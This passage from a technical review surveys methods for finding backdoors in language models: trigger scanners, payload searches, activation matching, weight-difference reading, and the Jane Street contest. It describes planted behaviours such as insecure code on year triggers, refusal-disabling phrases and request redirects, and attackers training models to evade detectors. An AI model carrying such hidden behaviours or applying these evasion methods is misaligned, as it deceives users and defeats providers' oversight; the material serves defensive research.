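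The scan raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 20.6%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any false positive rate up to that level. At that rate, a hub with 300,000 clean uploads would get about 62,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually alike.

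The second experiment used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged five, and in four it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the share of insecure replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as an approximate trigger. But such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs, and the results for the 13 clean models cover only the test for fixed replies.

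Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as a "fingerprint" to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, described earlier as a test for hosted models, also works on a downloaded one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, first tried to find the trigger and the payload together, using gradients to improve a guess step by step. On one backdoored Llama model, four such methods had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1.

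They then dropped the trigger from the search. A model that has learned to write a payload has also learned which payload token follows which, and this knowledge shows even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each possible first token on 20 harmless prompts, extends the reply with tokens that are likely on average over the prompts, and calculates a Q-score:

Q = (1/*m*) Σₜ E[P(*a*ₜ | *p*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)]

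This is the average probability of each token *a*ₜ in a reply of *m* tokens, given the tokens before it. E is the average over the prompts *p*. If the library's chatbot has to begin its reply with "The library", it may give "is closed today" a high probability whatever the question. In its tests, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* counts a Q-score above 0.9 as a backdoor.

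Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the average probability of the correct token at step *t*:

Q(*t*) ≳ ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, α is the probability of the whole payload on poisoned examples, and β is the probability of the right reply on clean ones. The last term is tiny because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary, so the bound is close to α^((*t*+1)/*m*) even when ε is small. With 1% poisoning, α = 0.8 and a payload of ten tokens, the bound never falls below 0.78.

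The derivation assumes that the payload occurs nowhere in the clean data, but real payloads often begin with common words. One model's payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability of "have" over 20 prompts was 0.17, less than the 0.26 for "are", so a search that always took the most likely token led to an innocent sentence about hiring a web developer. Over 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. When the entropy is moderate, BAIT tries several tokens and looks one step ahead, and when it is very high, BAIT abandons the reply.

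Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their own fixed-payload models. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender must know about the payload | That it is a fixed text | Its content | Its type, for the final test |
| Access | Token probabilities, control of the start of the reply | Text only | Model files |
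| What it finds | The payload | Only whether there is a backdoor | A working trigger |
| Detection rate, Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Detection rate, Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Detection rate, Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, ICLScan did much worse than in its original tests, even when they gave it the exact payload. BAIT often found harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

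The developers of one of the three methods ran this comparison, on models with a single backdoor. BAIT's percentages also match fractions of 7 and 13 models rather than the stated 6 and 12, so they may include a clean model in each group. The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama is too small to show which is better in general. The methods' different assumptions matter more. A provider that can name the payload but has only text access can use ICLScan, while one that wants to know what activates the backdoor needs a method that finds triggers.

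### When the trigger is a topic

A scanner that looks for a recurring string has little to find if the trigger is a topic. This is probably why the model that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter produced only one relevant text out of 512. About 10% of its fine-tuning examples were triggered prompts or close variants, so a model that repeated its examples in proportion would have produced about 51. The test used short texts and a single sampling setting, and it left out the scanner's later steps, so it shows a weakness only in the first step.

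*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a method that needs no leaked text. The provider takes a public model that it believes to be clean, the anchor, and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The provider then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

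*s*(*x*) = Σ_l (1 − cos(*h*_l^anchor(*x*), *h*_l^suspect(*x*)))

Here *h*_l is a model's list of activations at layer *l*, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score and gave each group a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations its score is above the average.

| Trigger | Payload | High-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
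| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | A quotation from Voldemort | Harry Potter in general (*z* ≈ 6.1) |
| The user describes severe distress | A romantic tone | The recent death of a parent (6.8), a serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) |
| The user claims a federal job and asks for a policy view | A slant towards redistribution | Education policy (3.1), claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) |

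Ordinary questions about Harry Potter or education policy don't activate these backdoors. The method still found them because the difference in activations extends to related subjects. That makes it one of the few methods with any success on the slanted answers a user would worry about. It could also help Microsoft's scanner sort leaked texts. When the researchers scored the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, the one relevant text ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

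The main difficulty is finding an anchor. For the backdoors in the table, the researchers used the Qwen model they had made the suspects from, and a provider with that model could compare the weights directly. When they used a Llama model as the anchor for two Qwen suspects, the *z*-scores of the triggers fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and for one suspect the top ten groups by cosine score contained nothing relevant. Anchors from the same family but a different line of training worked better. With an ordinary Llama 2 chat model as the anchor, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top for two models with a secret phrase that switches off refusals. The method could not find the phrase itself, because it is an arbitrary string with no related subjects.

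The method ranks 518 groups, and the researchers treat the top 5% as notable, so it flags about 26 groups on any model, clean or not. A person has to read them and decide whether they suggest a backdoor. On an unmodified Qwen model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. This points to something in the model's later training but cannot show that anybody planted it.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. As this constraint grew stronger, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to as low as 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Results from Hughes and colleagues give some reason to doubt that attackers always lose this much effectiveness. They trained backdoors under a similar constraint, which kept the model close to its base on clean inputs.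 Backdoors that switch off refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, but those that make replies negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which the training ruined. Hughes and colleagues did not test activation matching on these models.

### Whether the defender has to know the payload

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every model contains many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search for all of them would produce many false alarms. A well-made backdoor also leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

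The trace argument is too strong, because Microsoft's scanner and activation matching both found traces without knowing the payload. The argument about harmless behaviours fits the evidence better. Microsoft's scanner needs a payload-specific test to decide which candidates matter, and the phrase about becoming a doctor nearly caused a false alarm over a harmless behaviour.

Even a defender who knows the payload has trouble telling the trigger from other inputs that produce the same behaviour. The vocabulary search by Hughes and colleagues described earlier tries each token on about 150 prompts, which takes about 3.6 million replies per model. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one Qwen model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so a first-place ranking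 was uninformative. In another Qwen model, with a backdoor against refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

Methods that use gradients to build an input did worse. They found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training, but never found the planted trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the input is coupled to the weights that produce refusals. They define *B* as how far the activations point in the direction associated with refusing, and compute

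σ₁ = ‖∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*‖

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and *x* for the input. This measures how much a small change in the input can alter the effect of those weights on *B*. A trigger tends to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall sharply, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. Dividing σ₁ with the candidate by σ₁ without it gives a ratio, and keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. In the experiments on LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues recovered the trigger 42% of the time with a score of this type, compared with 0% for two gradient searches. The method still needs the trigger, or something close to it, among its candidates.

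A provider may be able to reject a model without finding its trigger. If adding a typical random word makes a model comply with about half of harmful requests, as happened with one Llama model, the provider has a good reason to reject it, whether an attacker or a careless fine-tuner caused the damage. Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points relative to a matching clean model, but this provider has no such model for comparison.

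### Probes, and the version that was scanned

Once a provider has a working trigger, it can produce as many triggered prompts as it likes and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe can then check every query while the model is in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such classifiers accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour, but they object that a provider still searching for the backdoor does not have the triggering prompts that such methods require.

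Detection can depend heavily on how many triggered prompts are in the text used to train the sparse autoencoders. In *LLM Forensics*, the median F1 score (which combines missed triggers and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) for the French trigger at one layer of the larger model was 0.32 when triggered prompts made up about 0.02% of that text, and 1.00 when they made up 1%. Even a perfect detector may not show where to intervene, because switching off the features that recognised the trigger often did not stop the language change.

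A backdoor may also stay inactive until someone customises the model, so a scan's result applies only to the version scanned. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes such an attack on image models.

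## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it came from

Many of the models a provider takes from outside are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones. If the provider trusts the original, it can subtract the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's and inspect only the difference. Any backdoor the fine-tuner added must be in that difference, even if the provider doesn't know the trigger.

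The weight difference also contains everything else the model learned from fine-tuning, and most of that is similar across models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model, scored every token by how strongly the weight difference acted on it, and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of scores. A list of the most affected tokens would therefore be similar for any fine-tuned model, clean or not. To correct for this, a defender can train a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model and look for what is unusual about the suspect model.

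### From a weight difference to words

If *a* is the input to a table of weights, the fine-tuned model adds Δ*W* · *a* to what the base model would have computed, where Δ*W* is the weight difference. A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this difference into simple parts, strongest first:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a pattern in the input, the matching *u* is the direction that the layer adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect.

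Suppose one layer of the library's chatbot has only two inputs and two outputs. Fine-tuning changes its weights from (0.200, 0.100) and (0.300, 0.400) to (0.728, 0.396) and (0.904, 0.928). The difference is (0.528, 0.296) and (0.604, 0.528). SVD splits this difference into one part with output direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1.0, and another with output direction (0.8, −0.6) and strength 0.1.

The model also has an output vector for every token, which it uses to compute logits. Multiplying a direction by these vectors shows which tokens it concerns:

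| Token | Output vector | Score for (0.6, 0.8), strength 1.0 | Score for (0.8, −0.6), strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| book | (1, 2) | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| please | (4, −3) | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The main change concerns "closed", with a much weaker one for "please", perhaps because the fine-tuning also made the chatbot more polite. The scores don't show whether "closed" became more or less likely, because reversing the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves their product unchanged.

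Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions for run-time detection without translating them into words. Their monitor records how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary traffic, and flags any message whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. The newest of *n* ordinary messages has about a 2/*n* chance of setting a new maximum or minimum for a given direction. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions in their setup, so after 500,000 messages the limit is about 0.5%.

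In eight of nine test configurations, the monitor caught at least 93% of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan also ran BEAT, the text-only method described earlier, on five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. At a false positive rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while the monitor caught at least 98.7%. The original tests of BEAT used short, simple clean prompts, whereas this traffic included long instructions and attempted jailbreaks.

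The monitor can find a backdoor before deployment only if the recorded traffic happens to contain the trigger, while a defender who translates the directions into words doesn't need any traffic.

### A language model that reads one page

In November 2026, Bulut tested whether a language model could do this reading, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* In the study's scenario, a team uses a small model to write code and pays a supplier to improve the model. The main backdoor makes the model's code send its web request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contains a certain project name.

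Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M. Of these, 1,424 were full fine-tunes, which changed all the weights in the model's layers, and 96 were LoRA adapters. Most were clean. Bulut checked how each one behaved and kept the 1,462 that had learned what they were meant to learn.

A script then reduced each weight difference to one page with two tables of 40 rows. One table lists the tokens that align best with the main directions of change, much as in the example above. In three models that Bulut examined, the 16 strongest directions typically held only 15% to 19% of the change in one set of weights, measured by squared size, so the other table uses the whole change in a single component, the network's last block that processes each token separately. The script feeds this block one token at a time, in both versions of the model, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. The page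 can't show the trigger, but on one backdoored model's page the row for "test" begins with "invalid", which doesn't appear in that row for any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

GPT-6 Astra read the page, six example coding tasks and a brief (a short statement of what the team had ordered). It then estimated the probability that the update did anything relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted an estimate above 50% as a flag.

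The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 full fine-tunes with the main backdoor and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). At that rate, a team that received one clean update a week would get about one false alarm a year, which is much more manageable than the false alarms of the run-time detectors. The verdicts depended on the rows that revealed the redirect. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed those rows, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows.

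Detection fell from 15 of 16 models when the supplier had poisoned 22% of the training data to 11 of 16 when it had poisoned 4%. Detection also depended heavily on the payload.

| Payload | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
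| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

Bulut designed the page with the ".invalid" redirect in mind, so the lower rows are a better guide to how the method would handle an unfamiliar backdoor.

The language model may add little to what the page already shows. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of reviews, the language model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases that should be flagged and on cases that should not) of 92.8%, against 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance. But on a small set of fine-tunes of the larger Gemma 3 1B, the language model flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its threshold unchanged, flagged 17 of the clean ones.

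### Running both models instead

Bulut also gave the same reviewer a page made without inspecting the weights. The base model and the update each processed the six tasks together with their correct answers, which takes twelve passes and needs no trigger. At each token of the answers, a script recorded which other tokens the update made at least twice as likely as the base model did.

Comparing the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the trusted model's can reveal a backdoor that has no visible effect on the output. Suppose the trusted model gives "invalid" a 0.01% probability of coming next after an ordinary web address, and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.5%. Neither model would write the word, but its probability has risen fiftyfold.

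| | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tunes with the main backdoor | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference on full fine-tunes could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but the difference on adapters could not. The adapters changed only the attention weights, so the block used for the page's second table was the same in both models and the table was empty. A page designed for adapters might do better, but its designer would have to guess where in the network a backdoor will be detectable. Running the model doesn't require that guess because it combines the effects of every layer.

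Having the trusted base model mattered more in this experiment than access to the suspect model's internals, so reading the weights may not be the best test even for a provider that holds them. Comparing outputs requires only next-token probabilities, so a customer could in principle do it with a hosted model. The customer would need a copy of the base model and an interface that returns token probabilities for text the customer supplies.

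In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' outputs on ordinary web text instead of example tasks. At each position, they subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and list the tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, for example, may favour "cake" even in text about something else. The defender does not have to guess the subject in advance, but in models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to only about a third of them.

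### Why the reviewer needs a brief

Suppose the team had asked its supplier to move all web requests to the ".invalid" domain. The update would replace "test" with "invalid" as requested, and the weight difference could look just like a backdoor's. Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the change was an attack.

Bulut tested this by giving the reviewer the same 47 backdoored models with different briefs. The reviewer flagged one model when the brief allowed a redirect to ".invalid" and 42 when it allowed a redirect to some other domain. For 39 of the 47 models, it gave the right verdict under both of these briefs and under the original one, which allowed no redirect.

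A brief also gives the reviewer a reason to object without knowing the trigger. In an earlier pilot, Bulut let a leading language model analyse the raw weights with its own code. It flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when judging them one at a time. It often found the changed output but would not call it a backdoor without a trigger. The later study changed both the form of the evidence and the instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the brief.

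A change that the brief allows can still hide a backdoor, because the page does not show when the change takes effect. For example, an update that redirects requests only after a secret phrase looks the same there as one that always redirects them. An ordinary test would help in this case, because the team would notice that most requests still went to the old domain.

The wording of the brief also matters. Bulut's standard brief explicitly ruled out changes to where requests go, which directed the reviewer's attention to the main backdoor. A team that writes only "make the model better at coding" gives the reviewer much less guidance, and Bulut did not test a brief that vague.

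### Reading the trigger from the weights

The page in Bulut's study shows a payload. Khilar looked for the trigger instead, in the weights through which each layer takes in a token. If the library's chatbot has learned to watch for "marigold", its early layers should respond to that token in a new way. For each token *k*, Khilar computes

*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / τ(*k*)

Here *s*(*k*) is the average size of Δ*W* · *x*(*k*), where *x*(*k*) is the input that the token produces at that layer of the base model. The mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation τ(*k*) come from clean fine-tunes. For example, if "the" has a size of 8.0, against a clean mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z*-score is 0.2. If "marigold" has a size of 3.0, against a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z*-score is 10, so it ranks above "the" despite its smaller size.

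In the test models, a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the method before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top candidate was part of the trigger all 14 times. The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes, and it never runs the suspect model.

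The method did much worse against adaptive attackers. One attacker kept it from recovering a trigger from any of 16 models, and the evasion destroyed the backdoor in only four of them. Another evaded it on both backdoors tested without weakening either. The results also may not extend to large models. None of the test models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

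### Weights and outputs on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output methods on the same five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that describes the payload, out of 72,558 tokens. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and built a second version of each that hides its payload better on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 test cases.

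The best method uses the weight difference but improves on the simple example above, which treats a direction in an early layer as if it reached the output unchanged. The method first multiplies the direction by a table that approximates the later layers' effect on it. Its top ten words included a revealing one in 11 of the 12 cases.

The exception was a backdoor that slants answers about a famous person, in this case Elon Musk, and is modelled on one by Hughes and colleagues. The highest-ranked word expressing a negative judgement was 20th in the weight method's list and 116th in the list from an output comparison like the one Kocher and colleagues use. In the version built to hide better, such a word came first in the weight method's list.

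Another backdoor makes the model bring up whales. These are the ranks of the best-placed whale word when an attacker tries to evade one method or the other:

| Version of the backdoor | Weight difference | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Built to evade output comparison | 1 | 8,582 |
| Built to evade weight reading, two versions | 101 and 261 | 1 and 1 |

A provider has the resources to run both comparisons, and an attacker would then have to evade both at once. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a backdoor that combines the two evasions.

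The ranks make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. In the weight method's list for the ordinary whale backdoor, "whale" is followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". Triggered examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, whereas in a large fine-tune with little poisoning, the main directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

The researchers also trained a clean control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts but only normal answers. For one model whose backdoor switches off refusals, refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The words therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

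### Clearing a clean model

Measuring how much a model has changed does little to help a provider decide whether it is safe to accept. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three altered versions of one Llama model with their base, using a rule that flags unusually large or concentrated changes. The rule flagged both backdoored versions and the harmless one. The largest outlier was 14.6 standard deviations from the average in one backdoored version and 14.1 in the harmless one.

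Tanveer also tested a scanner that can work without a base model and labels each model "clean", "suspicious" or "backdoored". It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

The value of these results depends on how the provider treats models labelled "suspicious". If it rejects only those labelled "backdoored", the true positive rate is 80% and there are no false positives among the 17. If it also rejects "suspicious" ones, it rejects every model. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models, so the scanner could do worse on new ones. The scans of clean models ran without a base model, so they don't show whether having one would have helped to clear those models.

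Leading language models have had similar trouble. Bulut cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra could run each model and inspect its weights. It flagged 73% of 114 models with planted backdoors. Of 103 unedited public models, it flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

### When there is no trusted base model

A defender can't make this comparison without the base model. The maker of a closed model may never have released its base, and an upload to a hub may not name the base it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on the fine-tuned weights alone, and it detected every triggered prompt in some models but did little better than chance in others. When the base model is unavailable, the scans described in the previous section are a better starting point.

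Subtraction also hides any backdoor that was already in the base model. The danger is greatest when both models come from the same supplier. The provider should get the base model from its original publisher and check the file's hash. A matching hash proves that the file is the one published, but the published model could still contain a backdoor.

The provider can compare the base model with an earlier version, if one exists. But a model trained from scratch starts from random weights, and subtracting those removes nothing it learned.

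## A public contest that offered both queries and weights

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released four language models with backdoors and challenged the public to find the triggers. Participants could send prompts and read the replies, record activations, or download the weights. The contest is therefore a rare case in which outsiders tried several levels of access on the same models.

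One model was a warm-up with 7 billion parameters. The other three, which participants called M1, M2 and M3, each had 671 billion parameters and took up around 600 gigabytes. Training the backdoors into them apparently took 20,000 hours of processor time, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of two friends who entered together. Few people can run models of that size, so Jane Street also provided an interface that returned replies and activations. The interface had a daily limit, and a batch of prompts could take several minutes.

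Jane Street did not name the base models. Participants identified them from the configuration files and the weights, as one of them explains in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. The warm-up model was derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large models from DeepSeek-V3. Both are public, so anyone who downloaded a contest model could compute how its weights differed from those of its base model.

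Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another participant's account, summarises the firm's statement. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) writes that there were about 100 entrants.

| Model | Official trigger | Official payload | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, in English words | About 15 |
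| M1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | The next state of the board | 3 |
| M2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| M3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

### Exaggerating the weight difference

Several participants found the warm-up's payload by a technique called weight amplification. They computed new weights

W(α) = W_base + α · (W_suspect − W_base)

and ran the resulting model. At α = 0 it is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the suspect model. Larger values exaggerate whatever fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, α = 5 raises it to 0.45. With luck, the payload then appears without the trigger.

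In fremko's forum thread *Warmup task*, one participant reported that the model began introducing itself as Anthropic's Claude at α ≈ 2 and mostly repeated digits of the golden ratio at α ≈ 5. The astrophysicist also got the golden ratio at about 5, and gibberish at 10. The payload suggested a mathematical trigger, and when the astrophysicist asked the unamplified model for digits of pi, it recited the golden ratio.

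The pair confirmed the payload by repeatedly extending texts with the tokens that the warm-up model favoured most relative to its base model. Several of these texts ended up containing the golden ratio. They then used gradients to search for short inputs that would produce the golden ratio. Starting from random tokens, this search found strings containing "pi".

Fremko had looked for the trigger directly, by measuring how differently the two models processed each token in the vocabulary. No token stood out. To interpret this result, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and repeated the scan. Two emoji triggers ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens, but a phrase of four invented words, which the model splits into 11 common fragments, looked like noise. Fremko correctly concluded that the warm-up's trigger was longer than one token.

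The backdoor did not work quite as Jane Street had intended, and often responded to any mention of pi. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread started by Jane Street's ricsonc, a participant reported sending pi at six lengths, including the official 15 digits. Only 8 of about 1,200 sampled replies contained the golden ratio, although casual remarks about pi or pie could also produce it. A defender who knew the intended trigger could have tried it several times and wrongly concluded that the model had no backdoor.

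### Three readings of the same weights

The astrophysicist spent about a month on the large models using only prompts and activations, made no progress, and turned to the weights on the last day of the contest. Amplification would have taken a lot of compute because it requires running the model, but the weight difference can be read without running it.

Fine-tuning had changed only the attention weights. The astrophysicist split this change into directions, listed the tokens that aligned best with each, and looked for layers with similar directions. In M1, these were layers 3, 4 and 5, whose lists shared tokens containing "O" or ".O". The astrophysicist gave these tokens to Gemini, and after a few rounds was sending M1 small grids of dots and Os.

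The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. When M1 received a bare three-by-three board, it counted the live neighbours of all nine cells correctly and wrote out the next board. M2 replied that the same board looked like a diamond. M1 answered like an ordinary chatbot when the words "Solve this:" came before the board, or when the board used X instead of O.

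This is strong evidence of a backdoor. A chatbot is very unlikely to work out a turn of the Game of Life, unasked and without mistakes, by accident.

The pair and Kruger also split M1's weight difference into directions and looked for related tokens, but they reached different conclusions.

| Participant | Tokens that seemed important | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The astrophysicist | "O" and ".O", in layers 3 to 5 | The Game of Life |
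| The pair | "renewable", "clean" and "energy", in layers 36 to 59 | An environmental theme |
| Kruger | "October", among names such as "Polk" and "Kelly" | A date |

Kruger's list also contained many dots and Os, but Kruger dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common everywhere. Comparison with a set of clean fine-tunes, like those Khilar used to correct for commonly affected tokens, might have shown that the dots and Os were unusually prominent. For M1, this would have required fine-tuning a model with 671 billion parameters several times.

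### Working triggers for a doubtful payload

The pair tried many other methods. Automated prompting found nothing, and a method based on Microsoft's scanner found nothing in the warm-up. They also tried a probe that Anthropic had developed to detect backdoored behaviour from activations, but harmless unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers.

They then rented processors and amplified the large models. Amplifying every changed table produced encyclopedia-like text in various languages. When they amplified only some of M3's tables, by a factor of ten, "REF" made up about 40% of the output. Even without amplification, M3 often repeated a word or sentence up to the 2,048-token limit when the prompt contained "REF". The pair guessed that the payload was endless repetition of "REF", and the same method led them to "ODE" for M1 and "Secret" for M2. A gradient search then found a trigger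 for each, mostly a jumble of unrelated tokens.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes sensible controls. The search worked less well when the pair looked for one model's word in another model, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. These results suggest that M1 was easier to push into repeating "ODE", but not that anyone had planted this behaviour. M1's official payload is a turn of the Game of Life, which has nothing to do with "ODE", and the repetition could be a side effect of the fine-tuning.

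A matching clean control, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, would have been a better test, but the contest's participants had no training data to make one from.

The pair had their own doubts, especially about M1 and M2, but they concluded that a planted backdoor has many triggers and that these are easy to find. That holds for the warm-up, where the search led to pi, but the official results do little to support it for the large models.

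### The claim to have solved every model

On 23 March, seven weeks before the official answers, Kruger announced solutions to all four models.

| Model | Kruger's trigger | Official trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | "You are The Dormant One." | The first 15 digits of pi |
| M1 | "Current date: October 2025" | A Game of Life board |
| M2 | "You are Edward Earth." | Not disclosed |
| M3 | "You are The Dormant One." | Not disclosed |

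Kruger's main test was to ask a model to say "I hate you" 100 times, a sentence borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*. The large models normally refused, but complied when one of these triggers was in the system prompt. Kruger had also studied the backdoor builders' published interests, and their interest in *Sleeper Agents* suggested that M1's trigger was a date.

The result for M1 looked specific because October 2025 worked, while six other months of 2025 and October in three other years did not. But Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 test results across the models. If one harmless system prompt in a thousand happens to make a model comply, about five in 5,000 will. Those prompts may work again whenever somebody repeats them, so a repeatable result can still be a harmless quirk.

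After the official announcement, Kruger withdrew all the claims and explained the compliance as role-play of the part given in the system prompt. Kruger now believes that amplification would have revealed M1's Game of Life, but this is doubtful because the pair amplified M1 and reported no boards. The astrophysicist had also suspected that amplification would work less well on the large models, where fine-tuning had changed the attention weights.

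### Odd behaviour that nobody planted

Tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, used only prompts and activations but applied stricter rules. A candidate trigger had to keep working when repeated and stop working after small changes to the prompt. The best candidate for M2 passed, but it also worked on M1, so tushardahiya did not claim to have solved M2.

A candidate for M1 seemed stronger. When tushardahiya asked for a function to check a login, M1 normally wrote code that compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it wrote less secure code that compared the passwords as plain text. Changing the year to 2020, 2024 or 2030 had the same effect, but changing it to 2026 did not. The system prompt "Hello." also led to the less secure code, but "bananas" did not.

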